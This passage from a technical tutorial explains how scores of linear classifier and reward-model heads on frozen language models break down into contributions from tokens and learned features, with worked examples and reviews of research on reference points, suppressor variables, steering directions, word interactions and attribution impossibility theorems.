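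The method splits the weight vector in the dot product instead of the hidden state. Its autoencoder learns from the rows of the model's output matrix, which hold one weight vector per vocabulary token. The arithmetic is otherwise the same. The dot products of the hidden state with the features and residual of $w_{\text{bug}}-w_{\text{insect}}$ add up to the difference in score between the two tokens.

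The "bug" example is better than average. Across 8,009 comparisons in six models, the median relative error before adding the residual was 10.1%, and the features alone favoured the correct token in 92.6% of cases. In the other 7.4%, a display without the residual would have shown the opposite preference. In a separate test on Gemma-4-E2B, the autoencoder captured most of the variance in the output matrix, but the reconstructed matrix gave the same top token as the original for only 33% of hidden states.

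Even when the residual is small, a score can be split into features in more than one way. *Sparse Readout Prism* notes that two autoencoders can reproduce the same score but divide it differently, and that a feature in one can correspond to several in another. The features are better treated as one possible description of the score than as its actual components.

### Features in averaged sentence vectors

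Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, applied learned features to the mean of the hidden states. They used three existing sentence-embedding models without changing them. Their developers had already tuned these models to place similar sentences close together, so they differ from ordinary language models. There is no classifier head. With $\bar z_i$ for the average activation of feature $i$ and $\bar h$ for the pooled vector, each feature's contribution is

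$$\bar z_i\,(d_i\cdot\bar h).$$

This is the column total from the table above, with the pooled vector in place of $u$. It measures how much a feature adds to the squared length of the sentence vector. To explain a classifier, we would use $\bar z_i(u\cdot d_i)$ instead.

On 20,000 English sentences, the features of nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, and punctuation contributed little. Individual features also had recognisable roles. For example, 92% of one feature's activations matched adjectives that modify nouns. Tehenan and colleagues trained the features to predict grammatical labels as well as to reproduce the vectors, which makes this match less surprising.

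The paper's formula treats the pooled vector as an exact sum of features, leaving out the reconstruction error. But the main dictionary has only 64 features, too few to reproduce every vector of several hundred coordinates, so the contributions add up only with an extra term for that error.

Tehenan and colleagues also point out that averaging hides how a feature's activity is spread across tokens. In a ten-token text, an activation of 1 at every token and a single activation of 10 both give $\bar z_i=1$. In a safety classifier, the first pattern might reflect the general topic and the second a single phrase, so a reviewer needs the individual rows as well as the totals.

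### Reward models that read only the features

A developer can get rid of the error term by fitting the head to the feature activations themselves. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such a reward model, SARM. They trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, discarded all later layers and put a linear head on the activations. With $v_i$ for the head's weight on feature $i$, the reward is

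$$r=\sum_i v_i z_i.$$

The breakdown leaves no remainder, because the head never receives the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder misses. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active at once.

SARM is not frozen in the sense used here, because the layers below its autoencoder are trained on preference data along with the head. The part of the autoencoder that computes the activations stays fixed. SARM also reads only the last token, so its explanations show which features produced the reward but not which words produced those features.

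The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder layer with a randomly initialised one of the same size reduced the score to 68.4, so the learned features helped. The result is weak evidence of how well a frozen language model would do with such a head.

The feature names need the same caution as the numbers. Zhang and colleagues collected texts that activated each feature and had GPT-4o describe what the texts had in common. One feature with a positive weight was labeled "Ethical considerations", but its examples include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." That sentence would fit a feature for polite closing phrases at least as well. Because the reward is exact, we know how much the feature contributed, but its name is still a guess about what it represents.

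A mean-pooled version for a frozen model would fit a head to $\bar z$, the feature activations averaged over the text. The score would then be exactly $b+\sum_i v_i\bar z_i$, and the table would have one cell per token and feature, with no error column. The head would lose any evidence the autoencoder fails to capture, so its accuracy would need checking against an ordinary linear head on the same texts.

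### Tracing a feature back to its sources

The breakdowns by feature and by source word can also be combined. In the usual designs, an active feature's value is a linear function of the hidden state, so the method for splitting $a_t$ by source word can also split $z_{t,i}$, with the autoencoder's weights for that feature in place of $u$.

Hong and colleagues did this for a few features of Llama-3.1-8B. In a sentence about climate change and urban planning, a feature labelled "climate change and its associated impacts" had an activation of 15.7 at the word "change". The source split attributed 16.5 to "climate" and 0.6 to "change", with other words accounting for the difference. Twenty tokens later, at "environmental", the feature had an activation of 7.5, to which "climate" contributed 9.4 and "environmental" itself contributed −0.7. A table of tokens and features would have listed this activation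 under "environmental", and a reader would probably not have questioned it. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common the problem is.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace a linear probe's score through the features of earlier layers. Their probes score a single position in frozen Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B models. To do this tracing, they replace each small network with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the network's output instead of reproducing its input. The prediction is approximate, so this method also has an error to account for.

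In Gemma, the toxicity score rose most sharply at layer 22 and the truthfulness score at layer 14. In layers where the toxicity probe was accurate, a few strongly active features had most of the influence on its score. This pattern was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the features that affected the probe's score but not the next token cut the toxicity score by 60% and the truthfulness score by 29%. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking facts draws on more widely distributed parts of the model, some of which also help choose the next word. A short list of features may therefore explain a toxicity score fairly well but leave out much of what produced a truthfulness score.

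## Choices that change the contributions but not the predictions

The splits by position, source word and feature all start with a folded vector and measure each contribution from a zero point. The classifier's predictions don't determine the zero point, because we can move it without changing any score. In practice they don't fully determine the vector either, so two equally accurate heads can credit different words.

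### Where to put zero

Take any vector $r$, subtract it from every hidden state, and make up the difference in the intercept:

$$s=(b+u\cdot r)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{u\cdot(h_t-r)}{T}.$$

Each contribution falls by $u\cdot r/T$, the intercept rises by $u\cdot r$, and the score stays the same. The vector $r$ is the reference point. Most of the contributions so far used $r=0$, but the film review can be split in many other ways:

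| Reference point | sharp | witty | mess | Intercept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.33 | 2.33 | −1.67 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1), the training mean | 1.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (2, 0), the state of "sharp" | 0 | 1.00 | −3.00 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| (4, 1), the state of "witty" | −1.00 | 0 | −4.00 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Depending on the choice of $r$, "sharp" can count in favour of a positive classification, against it, or not at all. Percentages change too, with "witty" supplying 64% of the positive contributions in the first row and all of them in the third. The differences between the words' contributions stay the same, so the words' ranking and the effects of removing them do too. Although $r$ has thousands of coordinates, it affects the contributions only through the number $u\cdot r$.

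The reference point $r$ should fit the question. With $r=0$, a contribution is the effect of replacing a hidden state with zeros. Few people want to know this, because a language model never produces such a state. With $r$ set to the training mean, a contribution measures how a token differs from the average the head saw in training. The intercept in the second row is 0.5, the constant $k$ that the head had before folding. Anyone who standardises the hidden states and multiplies them by the saved weights is therefore using the training mean as the reference point, perhaps without realising it.

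The training mean depends on the mix of training texts. If half of them are harmful but only one conversation in a thousand is harmful in deployment, most ordinary words will get negative contributions. The average hidden state over ordinary traffic is a better reference point for explaining why a monitor flagged one conversation and not the others.

To explain an alarm, I would measure contributions from the decision threshold $\tau$ by choosing $r$ so that $u\cdot r=\tau-b$. The contributions then add up to $s-\tau$, the margin by which the text passes the threshold. A token's contribution is positive if a text made up entirely of tokens with its score would trigger the alarm. With $\tau=0$, the three words of the review contribute 1.17, 2.17 and −1.83. The heatmap now also shows that the nine neutral words, which earlier pulled the review's score down to 0, count against the review. Each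 contributes −0.04, compared with 0 when measured from zero.

The reference point can also differ by position. Bajwa and Poesio's pairs of texts contain the same reply under an honest and a deceptive persona. If we subtract the honest version's hidden state at each position from the deceptive version's, the contributions add up to the difference between the two scores and show at which words the persona had its effect. But if we can choose the reference point freely at every position, we can produce any contributions. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem for deep Taylor decomposition, which explains a network by expanding it around a chosen "root point". In complex settings, this choice can yield almost any explanation.

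### Why attribution methods agree on a linear head

Agreement between attribution methods means very little on a linear head, although developers often compare several methods and take agreement as a good sign. Suppose $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and we measure each input from its mean $\bar x_j$.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope of $f$ by the distance from the reference point, which gives $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from $\bar x$ to $x$ and multiplies it by the same distance. The slope of a linear function is $w_j$ everywhere, so both methods give the same result.

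For Shapley values, we reveal the inputs one at a time and average each input's effect over all possible orders. If the inputs are independent, those already revealed tell us nothing about the rest, so every hidden input stands at its mean. With the inputs in $S$ revealed, the expected output is

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\bar x_j.$$

Revealing input $j$ changes this by $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$, whichever inputs came before it. Every order gives the same number, and so does the average.

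When inputs are correlated, the identity still holds in the many implementations that replace hidden inputs with their means, but it fails in those that use conditional averages. Wilming and colleagues show in a two-input example that, with conditional averages, one input's Shapley value depends partly on the value of the other.

For a mean-pooled head, we can treat each hidden state as one input and replace the states we remove with $r$. All three methods then compute the same formula, $u\cdot(h_t-r)/T$, so their agreement on a dashboard is not independent confirmation. Shapley values computed by deleting words and rerunning the language model are different, because words interact inside the model.

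Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used this identity as a sanity check in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. SHAP is a widely used method for computing Shapley values. Their linear probe classified the sentiment of film-review sentences from sparse-autoencoder features at the last token of a frozen GPT-2 Small. They also fitted a small nonlinear probe, on which the methods can differ, and the three methods' rankings of 116 features still correlated at 0.42 to 0.80. To test these rankings against GPT-2 itself, they changed each feature inside the model and measured how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. The rankings correlated with the size of this effect at only 0.20 to 0.28.

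For the linear probe, the raw weights predicted the direction of the effect fairly well (correlation 0.41), but the attributions averaged over sentences did not (−0.05). The averaging is probably responsible, because deviations from the mean cancel over many sentences and the sign that remains is mostly noise.

The same study shows how the choice of reference point can bias a test. Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to add or remove sentiment, then checked whether attribution identified the features that had changed. Using the original sentence as the reference would have made the attributions proportional to the change itself and inflated the result. They used training sentences instead, and attribution identified the changed features well after an insertion (AUROC 0.79) but hardly better than chance after a deletion (0.52). This is probably because a feature switched off by the deletion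 is at zero, which is close to the average value of a rarely active feature.

### Scores for several classes

In a classifier with two or more classes, adding the same vector $q$ to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change every contribution.

Suppose a film-review classifier has the weight vectors $(2,-1)$ for positive, $(1,0)$ for neutral and $(0,0)$ for negative. "Witty", with the hidden state $(4,1)$, has token scores of 7, 4 and 0. Adding $(-2,0)$ to all three weight vectors changes the scores to −1, −4 and −8. "Witty" now appears to count against a positive review, although the classifier makes the same predictions.

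In both versions, "witty" favours positive over negative by 7 and positive over neutral by 3, so we should report these differences. To explain one class against all the others, we can subtract the average weight vector from each class's weights, which gives "witty" a score of 3.33 for positive. A penalty on squared weights produces this version automatically, because among all the shifted versions, the one whose weight vectors sum to zero has the smallest penalty. Software that fixes one class's weights at zero reports contributions relative to that class.

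Another option is to explain the logarithm of the predicted probability $p_A$. Its slope with respect to the pooled vector is

$$u_A-\sum_k p_k u_k,$$

which also stays the same when we add $q$ to every vector. It compares class A with a mixture that gives more weight to the likelier classes. But this slope changes from text to text, so it describes small changes and doesn't give an exact split of the logarithm.

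### Weight on an input unrelated to the label

Even with two classes and an agreed zero, a large contribution can come from something that has no relation to the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels of a brain recording. The first contains a signal of interest plus noise, such as a heartbeat, and the second contains only the noise:

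$$x_1=\text{signal}+\text{noise},\qquad x_2=\text{noise}.$$

The weights $(1,-1)$ recover the signal perfectly. The second channel gets as much weight as the first, even though it can't predict the label at all on its own. In another of their examples, an uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model adjusts for age by giving it a nonzero weight.

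A heatmap of contributions can mislead when the head uses one coordinate to cancel part of another. If one coordinate of a hidden state responds to both praise and slang, and another only to slang, a sentiment head would learn weights of about $(1,-1)$. If "gonna" has the state $(1,0)$ and "lol" has $(0,1)$, the first contributes $+1/T$ and the second $-1/T$. A reader would take "gonna" as evidence of positive sentiment and "lol" as evidence against it, when the head is only cancelling out slang.

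Haufe and colleagues call the weights a *filter*, and show how to calculate a *pattern* that indicates where the signal appears. For a single score, the pattern is the covariance matrix of the inputs times the weights, divided by the variance of the score. If signal and noise are independent with variance 1, the score also has variance 1, and the pattern is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

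If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the filter and the pattern point in the same direction and the suppressor disappears. Standardisation makes the variances equal but leaves the inputs correlated, so the filter and pattern can still differ. A penalty that sets most weights to zero doesn't solve this either, because a filter with few nonzero weights can still extract a signal that appears in many channels.

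Wilming and colleagues worked out how much importance popular explanation methods give a suppressor whose noise is correlated with the informative input's. They count an input as important only if it is statistically related to the label. By this standard, gradients, SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around one example) and counterfactual explanations all fail because they give the suppressor some importance. The pattern and a few other methods that use the correlations in the training data give it none.

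Tests of faithfulness also fail by this standard, because removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse. I think this result shows the flaw in the standard, since the classifier does use $x_2$ and changing $x_2$ changes the score. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that such weights don't indicate a badly fitted model, because the model needs them to filter out noise. A contribution correctly describes this calculation, but it isn't evidence that the word or feature is typical of the class.

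The pattern has the opposite weakness. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) criticizes the pattern for depending on the weights only through the predictions. If we add a third input that equals the signal and fix its weight at zero, its entry in the pattern is 1, although the classifier ignores it. If we used the pattern instead of $u$ to score tokens, we would also lose the exact sum.

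It is therefore better to keep the contributions and add a separate check. For a table of tokens and features, a developer can correlate each feature's average activation with the label across texts. A feature that contributes heavily but barely correlates with the label is probably a suppressor, and the display should mark it as one.

### Directions for reading and directions for steering

The difference between filter and pattern also matters for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour. Many people use a fitted head's weight vector for this. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for steering towards it. They studied truthfulness and sentiment, using last-token hidden states from three unmodified instruction-tuned models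 with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

They compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two class means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the hidden states within the classes. A small $\lambda$ gives a filter that corrects for correlated noise. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches $\Delta\mu$. This is also the pattern of the fully corrected filter, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out, because multiplying by the covariance undoes the correction. The two ways of fitting a head that Bajwa and Poesio compared, logistic regression and the difference of class means, are therefore roughly a filter and a pattern.

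The best directions for reading reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for $\Delta\mu$. Steering worked better with directions closer to $\Delta\mu$ in all six combinations of model and concept. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the direction at or near the reading optimum had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$.

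For sentiment, the best reading direction initially steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$. But the head used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for reading and steering, an intermediate direction that had steered better than $\Delta\mu$ in all three models kept its advantage in only one. The separation between reading and steering persisted in all six combinations, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

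The evidence covers only two concepts, and Sadeghi and Becker report reading accuracy but no steering results for mean-pooled states. It is still a good reason not to treat $u$ as the direction in which the model represents a concept. A heatmap made with $u$ explains the classifier's score, but a developer who wants to change the model's behaviour should also test $\Delta\mu$.

Erasing a concept raises the same issue. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) states that removing the filter removes only what one detector reads, while removing the pattern removes the linear information. In the two-channel example, projecting out $(1,-1)$ leaves $x_1+x_2$, which still contains the signal, so a new head could detect it. Projecting out $(1,0)$ leaves only noise.

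### Refitting the head

Different directions can also predict the labels equally well. Mean pooling makes this especially likely, because the labels constrain only the averages, not the individual tokens.

Suppose two hidden-state coordinates have the same average over tokens in every training text. Linear heads with weights $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$ then all give each training text the same score. For example, a two-token text with hidden states $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ has mean $(1,1)$, so all three heads score it 2 before the intercept. The first head attributes all of that score to the first token, the second divides it equally, and the third attributes it all to the second token. Of the three, a penalty on squared weights selects $(1,1)$, but the labels give no reason to prefer it.

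In real data, the averages would be only nearly equal, and small chance differences in the sample would determine the weights. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, which fits weighted visual features to brain responses, notes that correlated predictors make a model's weights less stable without reducing its performance. Haufe and colleagues often saw filters differ considerably between recordings of the same person in the same session, while the patterns stayed relatively stable.

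A developer can measure this instability by refitting the head on resampled data. None of the steps requires another run of the language model if the hidden states are on disk:

1. Draw 50 or so new training sets from the original texts, with replacement. Texts that belong together, such as two answers to one question, should stay together.
2. Repeat the whole fit on each set, including the standardisation, and fold each head separately.
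3. Discard the heads that are clearly less accurate on held-out texts. Sadeghi and Becker's rule for directions works here too: keep those whose AUROC is within one standard error of the best, with the error calculated for the difference between the two.
4. Divide each head's scores by their standard deviation over a fixed set of texts, because refitting can change the overall scale.
5. Calculate the contributions for the text in question with every remaining head, using the same reference point.

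When contributions are measured from zero, a large constant coordinate in the hidden state can shift them all up or down together from one head to the next, which can be mistaken for a difference in how the heads score individual words. The last step removes most of that shift by measuring from the average hidden state, so the differences that remain are real.

For each word, the display can show the median contribution and the range that covers, say, 90% of the heads. If the range includes zero, the word should be white or grey. When the contributions of two neighbouring words vary between heads, their sum may still be stable, and the display can show them as one phrase. Averaging the folded heads also averages their contributions, so the split remains exact.

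A stable contribution can still be unfaithful. All the refits use the same language model and draw on the same texts, so they can share a mistake. With enough data, a suppressor also gets a very stable weight. The check only detects explanations that depend on which texts happened to be in the training set.

If the contributions are unstable, the best remedy is to train on more labelled texts. A stronger penalty also helps, but it moves the head towards the difference of class means, which was much less accurate for both concepts in Sadeghi and Becker's tests. A developer may therefore have to accept a less accurate classifier to get more stable contributions.

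## What goes wrong when words interact

One fixed number per word cannot describe a phrase like "not good", because the effect of "good" depends on the word before it. More labelled texts can make the contributions stable, but they cannot remove this limit. A frozen language model can handle such phrases, but the exact split of its score can still mislead a reader about which word mattered.

Let $f$ be the score of a text in which either of two words may be present or absent. Their interaction is

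$$I=f(\text{both})-f(\text{first})-f(\text{second})+f(\text{neither}).$$

The interaction between words is their joint effect on the score minus each word's individual effect. If each word adds a fixed amount to the score, the interaction is zero.

The value depends on what "absent" means. Deleting a word shortens the text, which under mean pooling creates an interaction by itself. This is why the removal effects of "sharp" and "witty" were not additive in the film review. To isolate what happens inside the language model, we can replace each absent word with a blank token, which keeps $T$ the same. We do this in the two-word numerical examples below.

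### Why fixed word scores cannot handle negation

Suppose a classifier gives every word a fixed score $w$ and averages the scores. To rank "good" above "bad", it needs $w_{\text{good}}>w_{\text{bad}}$. To rank "not bad" above "not good", it needs

$$\frac{w_{\text{not}}+w_{\text{bad}}}{2}>\frac{w_{\text{not}}+w_{\text{good}}}{2},$$

which simplifies to $w_{\text{bad}}>w_{\text{good}}$. No set of word scores meets both conditions. An intercept cancels from both comparisons, and a sigmoid leaves the ranking unchanged, so neither helps.

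A separate score for each position would get around this proof, because "good" is the first word of one text and the second word of the other, but it fails if the classifier should also rank "very good" above "very bad". The adjective is in second position after both "very" and "not", so "good" would have to score both higher and lower than "bad" in that position.

A head fitted to the lookup vectors, before the first layer, has this limitation. In later layers, attention can give "good" a different hidden state after "not" than after "very", and a linear head can then rank all six texts correctly.

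### Two facts that matter only together

Now suppose a reward model should give a bonus to medical answers that name a drug and state its dose, but no bonus for either fact alone. With $T$ fixed, the interaction of the two facts under mean pooling is

$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\cdot\big[h_t(\text{both})-h_t(\text{first})-h_t(\text{second})+h_t(\text{neither})\big].$$

If the hidden state at position $t$ does not depend on the second fact, then $h_t(\text{both})=h_t(\text{first})$ and $h_t(\text{second})=h_t(\text{neither})$, so the bracket is zero. The same holds if the state does not depend on the first fact. The head can therefore raise the score for the pair alone only if at least one hidden state already encodes the combination, in a direction that is not orthogonal to the folded vector. Otherwise, the two facts together change the score by the sum of their separate effects.

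A threshold partly solves the problem of detecting two facts together. If each fact adds 1 to a score that starts at 0, a threshold of 1.5 flags a text that states both facts but not a text that states one of them once. However, a text that states one fact twice could also reach 2 and be flagged. A threshold doesn't help with negation, because the word scores then rank the texts in the wrong order.

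In a left-to-right model, hidden states before the later fact cannot depend on it, so the bracket is zero at those positions. The whole interaction therefore appears at the later fact or after it. If the drug comes first, a heatmap may show the bonus at the dose, even though the bonus depends on both the drug and the dose.

### "Not good" in numbers

In an invented example, a left-to-right model and a mean-pooled head with an intercept of 0 score four two-token texts as follows:

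| Text | Contribution of position 1 | Contribution of position 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (blank) (blank) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (blank) good | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| not (blank) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| not good | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The classifier classifies all of them correctly. The interaction is $-2-(-0.5)-3+0=-4.5$, which is entirely at position 2. A heatmap of "not good" would leave "not" white and colour "good" as strongly negative, although "good" on its own raises the score by 3.

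There are several other ways to assign numbers to the two words:

| Account | not | good | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position contribution | 0 | −2 | −2 | What each position adds to the head's output |
| Effect alone | −0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | What the word does in an otherwise blank text |
| Deletion effect | −5 | −1.5 | −6.5 | How much of the score goes away if we remove this word and keep the other |
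| Shapley value | −2.75 | 0.75 | −2 | The word's average effect over both orders of adding the words |

To compute the Shapley values, we average each word's effect on the score over the two orders in which the words can be added. If we add "not" first, it changes the score by −0.5, and "good" then changes it by −1.5. If we add "good" first, it changes the score by 3, and "not" then changes it by −5. The averages are −2.75 for "not" and 0.75 for "good".

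For two words, the last two rows follow from the interaction $I$. A word's deletion effect is its effect alone plus $I$, so the sum of the two deletion effects includes $I$ twice. A word's Shapley value is its effect alone plus $I/2$, so the sum of the two Shapley values includes $I$ once.

An editor who wants to raise the score needs the deletion effects. Removing "not" raises it by 5, while removing "good", which is red in the heatmap, raises it by only 1.5. Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide the score between the words, but they don't predict the effect of either edit. An engineer who wants to know which positions the head's score came from needs the position contributions. None of these accounts is wrong, but a heatmap that isn't labelled with the one it shows will mislead some readers.

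### Why transformers are not additive in words

The negation proof shows that fixed word scores fail on a handful of phrases. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove a broader result about transformers, the attention-based networks that include the language models discussed here. They consider additive models of the form

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(t_i),$$

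where $w_i(t_i)$ is a fixed score for token $t_i$ at position $i$. No choice of parameters makes a transformer equal to such a model on all texts up to a maximum length of two or more tokens, unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof uses texts that repeat one token, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". Every position starts with the same vector. Attention weights add up to 1, so attention averages identical vectors and returns the same vector however many there are. The small network then gives the same output at every position, and the argument repeats at each layer. All these texts therefore get the same score. An additive model would add $w_2(\text{perfect})$ for the second token, so that number must be zero, and so must every other score after the first position.

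The proof assumes that the model has no information about positions and that the head reads a single token. The result still holds with mean pooling, because the average of identical hidden states is that same state. It fails with sum pooling, because the score then grows with every repetition.

Real models receive position information. Many also start with a special token. Its share of the attention shrinks as the text grows, so these models can tell the repeated texts apart. Leemann and colleagues treat the special token like any other. They argue that a network of realistic size could not use position information to undo the effect of the softmax for every possible text. This is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof, so the experiments on unmodified architectures matter.

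In one experiment, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 classifiers were trained on synthetic texts made from ten words. Each word had a fixed weight, and the true log-odds for a text were the sum of its words' weights. Each repetition of "perfect" in a test text should have raised the log-odds by 1.5, but the transformers' scores stayed almost constant. A simple fully connected network learned the sum well.

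A trained four-layer BERT gave 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", and −2.5 for "worst worst". To match these outputs, an additive model must assign −2.6 to "worst" in first position and 0 to "perfect" in second position. It therefore predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT gave 0.0.

BERT's behaviour here looks like averaging, which also explains the theorem's limits. When all texts have the same length, an average of word scores is additive, and a transformer can compute it by giving every token equal attention. The contradiction comes from comparing texts of different lengths. Negation is a separate problem that occurs even when the lengths are equal.

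The theorem is consistent with the exact split because the score is additive in the hidden states, not in the input words. In the theorem's setting with mean pooling, if "perfect" alone scores 2.5 and the intercept is 0, its contribution is 2.5 in a text of one word, 1.25 per word in a text of two and 0.83 per word in a text of three. The contributions always add up to 2.5, but "perfect" has no fixed contribution that we could reuse in every text.

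### Two numbers per word

Leemann and colleagues suggest describing each word with two numbers instead of one. Their softmax-linked additive log odds model, SLALOM, gives a token a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and predicts

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

A token's value is the score of a text that contains only that token. Its importance determines how much weight it gets relative to the other tokens in a text. The formula is the same as for learned attention pooling, but it uses two fixed numbers per token instead of the hidden states.

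The method explains a text by running the classifier on thousands of variants and fitting each token's value and importance to the outputs. One version uses random pairs of the text's tokens, and a more accurate one uses copies with a few tokens deleted. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance. A text containing only "the" would look positive, but other words easily outweigh it.

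SLALOM fitted the models trained on the synthetic data better than fixed word scores did. Mean squared error fell from 0.284 to 0.099 for a two-layer BERT, but only from 0.248 to 0.222 for a two-layer GPT-2.

In a more practical test, Leemann and colleagues used classifiers trained on film and restaurant reviews, deleted up to ten random tokens, and compared the predicted change in score with the actual one. SLALOM's error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method. When they tested only the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM did about as well as SHAP on the film reviews and took 3.8 seconds per text instead of 11.6. None of these classifiers used a frozen model or mean pooling, but SLALOM needs only a classifier's outputs, so a developer could fit it to a mean-pooled head too.

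SLALOM would still score "not good" incorrectly. It predicts a weighted average of the values, so its score has to lie between −0.5 and 3, the scores of the two words alone, but the actual score is −2. Whenever "not" alone scores between "bad" and "good", SLALOM scores "not good" at or above "not" and "not bad" at or below it, when the order should be reversed. Leemann and colleagues say the method doesn't cover the meaning of phrases and clauses. Deleting random tokens from a review probably tests mostly how the remaining words share the weight, so the 70% figure is not evidence about negation.

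### What attributions cannot reveal about a model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a heatmap to predict what an edit will do can be no better than guessing. Their result covers the large family of attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers on its heatmap add up to the score.

An attribution method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-input functions, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

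The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to an input near its current value, such as "it rises" and "it falls". For any decision rule, the worst-case rate of correct answers for models that fit the first description plus the worst-case rate for models that fit the second is at most 1, a total the user could also reach by tossing a coin.

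With a single input and a single reference point $r$, completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(x)-f(r)$. If the attribution is 1, the function is higher at $x$ than at $r$, but at $x$ itself it could be rising, falling or flat. In general, for any behaviour near $x$ and any number $\phi$, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that behaves that way near $x$ and gives the input an attribution of $\phi$. They change the model only far from $x$, where the reference inputs are.

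This requires inputs that can vary over a range, at least some reference inputs outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to include the constructed ones. Neural networks usually qualify. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A word that is only present or absent has just two, but Shapley values fail in the same way there. Here are two invented models with identical Shapley values of −2.75 for "not" and 0.75 for "good":

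| | $f$(neither) | $f$("not") | $f$("good") | $f$("not good") | Score change if we remove "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | −0.5 | 3 | −2 | +5 |
| Second model | 0 | −6.5 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The Shapley value of "not" is strongly negative in both, yet removing the word lowers the second model's score.

Because a worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often such models occur, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple random family, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, and showed that under their conditions the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attributions could predict how the output responds to small changes in an input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no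 method did clearly better than chance on images. These networks did not process language, so the experiments show that the problem occurs in trained networks but don't measure how large it is for text classifiers.

Linear models are an exception because all these methods recover them correctly. The contributions are therefore reliable for the head but not for the words, which reach the head through a nonlinear language model.

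Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. A gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and repeated evaluation works for larger ones. In their example, a user wants to know whether small changes to ten pixels affect a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. With about 20,000 evaluations, the user can detect more than 90% of real effects with no false alarms.

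Measuring the effect of deleting one word takes one more run of the model. Doing this for every word of a 200-word text takes 200 runs, but doing it for every pair of words takes 19,900, so methods that report word pairs have to reduce that number.

Treating several words as one unit also makes some questions easier. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives both an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated inputs, and a positive result for attributions to groups. In our example, the contribution, deletion effect and Shapley value of "not good" as a single unit are all −2.

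*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its only premise is the "Rashomon property", roughly that equally good models can differ in which feature matters more. This problem can occur even if every interaction is zero, and is closer to the instability of refitted heads than to the problems interactions cause.

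### Token attributions as training rewards

Interactions cause more problems when a developer uses attributions to train another model. A reward model normally gives one number for a finished answer, which makes it hard to tell how much each token contributed to it. Several methods therefore divide the reward among the tokens.

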